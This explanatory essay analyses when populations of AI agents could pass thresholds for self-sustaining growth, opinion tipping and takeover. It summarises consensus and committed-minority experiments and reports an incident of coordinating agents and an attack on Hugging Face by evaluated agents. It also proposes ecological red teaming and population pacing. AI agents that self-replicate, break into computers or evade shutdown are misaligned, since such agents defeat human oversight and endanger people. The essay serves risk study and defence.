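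A shortage of computers would cap the population but do little to prevent growth from starting. In the invented case, the lower threshold rises only from 463 to about 570, but the population stops growing at about 4,800. Whether that would be safe depends on how much harm 4,800 agents could do. If the limit were 20 million agents instead of 20,000, scarcity would offer little protection.

Detection may be the best protection, since larger groups send more messages and use more computers, which could make them easier to notice. Each doubling in size raises a group's chance of success by only about two percentage points, so the group gains nothing from growing if each doubling also raises its members' chance of disappearing by two points.

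But larger groups might also overwhelm the people trying to stop them. Suppose agents work alone and each adds an average of 0.1 agents in the time it takes defenders to shut down 20. A population of 100 would gain ten and lose 20, while a population of 1,000 would gain 100 and lose 20. The critical size would be 200, even without cooperation. The result that independent agents have no population threshold therefore holds only if defenders can remove the same share of agents at any population size.

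### Groups that are too large to agree

A larger group could also be weaker if its members couldn't agree on what to do. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) tested how large a group of AI agents can become before its members fail to agree.

The researchers gave each agent one of two options at random, with no reason to prefer either. They then picked one agent at a time, showed it what all the others had chosen and asked it to choose again, until each agent had taken about ten turns. The agents had no memory of earlier turns or instructions to agree. In groups of 50, agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while those running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

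Nine of the ten AI models followed the majority in much the same way. Let *m* be the lead of one option over the other as a share of the group, so that *m* is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone agrees. The chance that an agent chooses the leading option is approximately

½[1 + tanh(*bm*)],

where tanh is a standard S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. The number *b*, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the others. Physicists use the same equation to describe how the atoms in a magnet line up.

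The equation also explains why large groups have difficulty reaching full agreement. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent will choose the other option with a probability of about e^(−2*b*). If *b* is 2, this is about 1.8 per cent. A group of 30 would then average about 0.5 dissenters at a time, so it would often be unanimous, but a group of 500 would average about nine. Full agreement becomes likely only when the average is below one, which requires *b* to exceed half the natural logarithm of the group size, *N*. For most of the models, *b* also fell as the group grew.

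De Marzo and colleagues estimated that a group could readily agree up to a size of about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose agents still followed the majority strongly enough to agree in a group of 1,000, the largest size tested. When they let a group of 150 Llama agents split after each failure to agree, it kept splitting until the groups were small enough to agree.

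Larger size hinders the group in this experiment, whereas in Crawley and Tanaka's theory it helps. Both could be true of the same population, which might need 463 agents to grow but be unable to agree on a plan once it has more than 80. But the limits rose steeply with the models' general ability, and these models are now old. The experiment also left out leaders, voting and division of labour, which people use to run groups far too large for informal agreement. The agents in the OpenAI incident had begun to use some of these methods.

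The University of Konstanz announced the study under the headline *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*. But the comparison with people is weak, because it relies on Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many relationships a person can maintain (usually 150 to 200), and no people took part in the experiment. In Öz's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (2026), De Marzo is more cautious, saying the results show "a basic ingredient is in place" but not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

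### Changes that outlast their cause

Agents that follow the majority can agree easily, but someone might be able to push them into a position and leave them stuck there. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied this using groups of 50 agents, nine AI models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. As before, each agent saw what the others supported and then chose. This time the agents could also have a preference of their own, which the researchers represented by adding a bias, *h*, to the equation:

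½{1 + tanh[*b*(*m* + *h*)]}.

One pair of opinions was about whether to classify people by gender self-identification or by biological sex. Groups running Gemma 3 27B always settled on self-identification when they started evenly split. When 35 of the 50 agents started out favoring biological sex, some groups settled on that opinion and others on self-identification. When 45 did, almost every group stayed with biological sex.

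De Marzo and colleagues then added 35 stubborn agents that always supported biological sex classification. The other 50 agents adopted that view and kept it after the researchers removed the stubborn ones. No agent remembered the earlier pressure, but each still saw a majority for the new opinion and followed it. When the researchers tried to turn the same model against renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect, and the group returned to its original opinion after they were removed.

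This kind of lasting change was possible in more than 60 per cent of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for a Gemini model and 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. In some cases, adding stubborn agents equal to less than 10 per cent of the group tipped it. Larger groups offered no obvious protection. In tests with 20 to 500 agents, the majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew, while the agents' own biases weakened. In the earlier study, by contrast, the majority force usually fell with group size, so even the direction of this effect may depend on the model.

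These results are good evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss how a group will behave, but much weaker evidence that a few hostile agents could talk thousands of others into a takeover. The agents saw a list of opinions with no arguments, couldn't see their own earlier choices, and faced no penalty for changing their minds. "Misalignment" in this study means that a group settles on an opinion it would reject if it started evenly split, and some of the choices were as harmless as tea or coffee.

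### A share of the group or a number of agents

The number of agents needed to tip a group can also depend on what they are trying to get it to adopt. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a naming game. Two agents at a time each choose a word, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last three rounds. Once everyone has settled on one word, a committed minority switches to another and keeps using it.

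Earlier experiments with people had put the tipping point at about 25 per cent. For AI agents it varied widely, even between the same two words. In groups running a DeepSeek model, a committed 3 per cent could replace one word with another, but changing back took more than 63 per cent. Groups dropped some words without any committed agents and kept others no matter how many there were.

A minority could sometimes succeed with fewer agents by first promoting an intermediate word. In one case with a Qwen model, replacing a word directly took 17 per cent of the agents, but 14 per cent were enough if they briefly promoted an intermediate word, which unsettled the group, and then switched to the word they wanted. If they switched too late, the group settled on the intermediate word. Such shortcuts were uncommon. When the committed agents had to establish the intermediate word fully first, fewer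 than 10 per cent of the possible routes reduced the total share of agents needed across both steps.

In small groups the tipping point varied from run to run, but in large ones it settled at a fixed share of the population. If that share is 3 per cent, it takes three committed agents to tip a group of 100 and 300 to tip a group of 10,000. Adding ordinary agents to such a group therefore makes it harder for a fixed number of committed agents to tip it.

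Other changes do depend on the number of agents. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) used a similar game without committed agents to see which of two words a group would settle on. Three GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" about 60 per cent of the time. This rose to 72 per cent for ten agents, 98 per cent for 100 and practically 100 per cent for 1,000. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the AI model and the words.

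In one case, individual Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A developer who tested agents alone or in groups of five would have missed this reversal. To study very large groups, Flint and colleagues mostly used probabilities they had measured from the AI models instead of running every agent. This makes sense for a game with two words and a short memory, but would be much harder for agents that write programs and make plans.

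### Agreement, growth and takeover

All of these studies find thresholds, but passing one has quite different consequences from passing another.

| Threshold | What determines it | What happens beyond it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | The share of committed agents or, in some cases, the size of the group | The group settles on a different choice | Experiments and simulations with simple choices |
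| Growth | The number of cooperating agents, their success rate and their losses | The population tends to add agents faster than it loses them | A theory, with limited data on related tasks |
| Takeover | The combined power of the agents compared with everyone else's | The agents could disempower humanity | No direct measurement |

A population can pass any one of these thresholds without passing the others. Ten thousand agents might all agree on a harmless convention. Five hundred might be able to spread between badly protected computers but be unable to defeat a government. A population deployed by people might be powerful enough to take over without having added any members itself. The takeover threshold depends on how much power a coalition needs to win, which can change even if the number of agents stays the same.

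Passing the growth threshold might still lead to the critical point. Under the assumptions of the 463-agent example, a population of 1,000 would take about 87 attempts to reach a million if it grew at the average rate and never ran short of computers. If each attempt took a day, that would be about three months, which might give people plenty of time to respond. If each took an hour, it would be less than four days, which might leave almost no time. The growth threshold is therefore a poor guide to the critical point unless we also know how fast the agents work.

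People could also bring a population back below the growth threshold. If it had reached 10,000, they could shut down more than 95 per cent of it at once, which would leave fewer than 463 systems. Or they could raise the share they shut down during each attempt from 20 per cent to more than about 28 per cent, the success rate of a group of 10,000. Passing the threshold would be a point of no return only if people could do neither.

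Agreement could also lead to takeover if a population is already strong enough to win but unwilling to try. A committed minority might change what the rest do without making the group more powerful. The tipping experiments make this conceivable, though their agents faced no risk and had no strong reason to refuse. Most agents in the OpenAI incident seem to have joined because they expected to gain something, so we would need experiments in which following the majority was against an agent's interests or clearly wrong.

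### Testing sixteen agents and running ten thousand

According to Crawley and Tanaka, by October 2026 OpenAI had published no results on cyber tasks for groups of more than 16 agents. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of that family of models, reports that one agent running GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 71.2 per cent of SEC-Bench Pro tasks and four working together succeeded on 74.3 per cent. Of the four tests in OpenAI's table of cyber results, this is the only one with a score for a group of agents.

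Two months later, OpenAI was running far larger groups. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how an internal system solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. A group with about 10,000 agents running at once found the solution 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Work on the problem involved 2.7 million messages. Nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem in about 50 hours.

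Ten thousand agents is 625 times as many as 16. In the 463-agent example, a laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population decline, while a population of 10,000 would grow by about 8 per cent per attempt. But the two OpenAI figures come from different AI models and different kinds of task, and OpenAI says it monitored and isolated the agents working on the mathematics. The comparison shows how much larger deployments have become than the groups in published cyber tests, but it is not evidence that the mathematics agents were close to spreading.

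Whether danger jumps at a certain number of systems also depends on how we count them. Crawley and Tanaka treat a controller and its subagents as one member of the population if they act as a single system. A tightly managed team of 10,000 might then count as one very capable agent, whereas 10,000 agents that each chose their own work would count separately. Copies that can't work together don't add to the population, so developers would need to know how many agents can reach one another, including through channels nobody intended them to use.

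The first of Crawley and Tanaka's two proposals is "ecological red teaming". Red teaming means deliberately looking for ways a system could cause harm, and the ecological version would also test whether a population of systems could grow. In a controlled environment, researchers would measure how often groups of different sizes succeed at tasks such as breaking into computers or copying themselves. They would also measure how many new agents the captured computers could support, and how quickly people could find and shut down unauthorised agents. Researchers would use these measurements to obtain *p*(*N*), κ and μ, and from them estimate the critical size.

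"Population pacing" means increasing the number of agents gradually and measuring how their combined abilities change at each step. A developer would keep its deployments below the estimated critical size and repeat the measurements for every new generation of AI models, because a number that was safe for one generation could be dangerous for the next. If a new model raised the 16-agent success rate in the example from 10 to 15 per cent, the critical size would fall from 463 to about 90, assuming nothing else changed.

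In the example, groups of 32 agents succeed only about two percentage points more often than groups of 16, so a standard statistical test would need about 3,300 attempts at each size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Comparing groups of 16 and 256, which differ by about eight points, would need only about 270 attempts at each size. Widely spaced tests therefore need fewer attempts, but they require larger jumps in population, which pacing is meant to avoid.

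A large test could also be dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents in a cyber evaluation, and a realistic test of whether a population can spread has to give it somewhere to spread. Researchers could reduce the risk by using simulated networks and fake credentials, though agents that recognised the simulation might behave differently. They could also test parts of the process separately, such as breaking in or setting up a new agent, but this might miss the benefits of combining these skills, which create the threshold.

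No single developer can control how fast the whole population grows either. People can download some AI models and run them on their own machines, and agents from different companies might cooperate. Crawley and Tanaka allow for a population with several kinds of agent, but assume that the proportions stay fixed as it grows. A population that recruited stronger agents over time could have a lower critical size than the one estimated from its early tests.

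Legal rules and company policies mostly assess AI one model at a time. As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has the high-impact capabilities that bring it under the rules on systemic risk. Running 10,000 copies of the model instead of 16 doesn't change the number of calculations used to train it. Regulators can also consider how many people and businesses use a model, but they can't tell from the number of users how many agents are working together.

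OpenAI likewise judged that "the GPT‑5.6 models" did not cross its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model threshold could still cover groups if the developer tested groups of realistic size before deciding whether the model had crossed it. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026), one of the researchers behind the naming-game studies, considers agents that deal with one another on behalf of different people. Baronchelli writes that asking whether a single model behaves well still matters but is "the wrong size for this world". For a population threshold, a developer would have to report at least the largest number of agents it had tested together, the largest number it planned to run together, and whether those agents could communicate with anyone else's.
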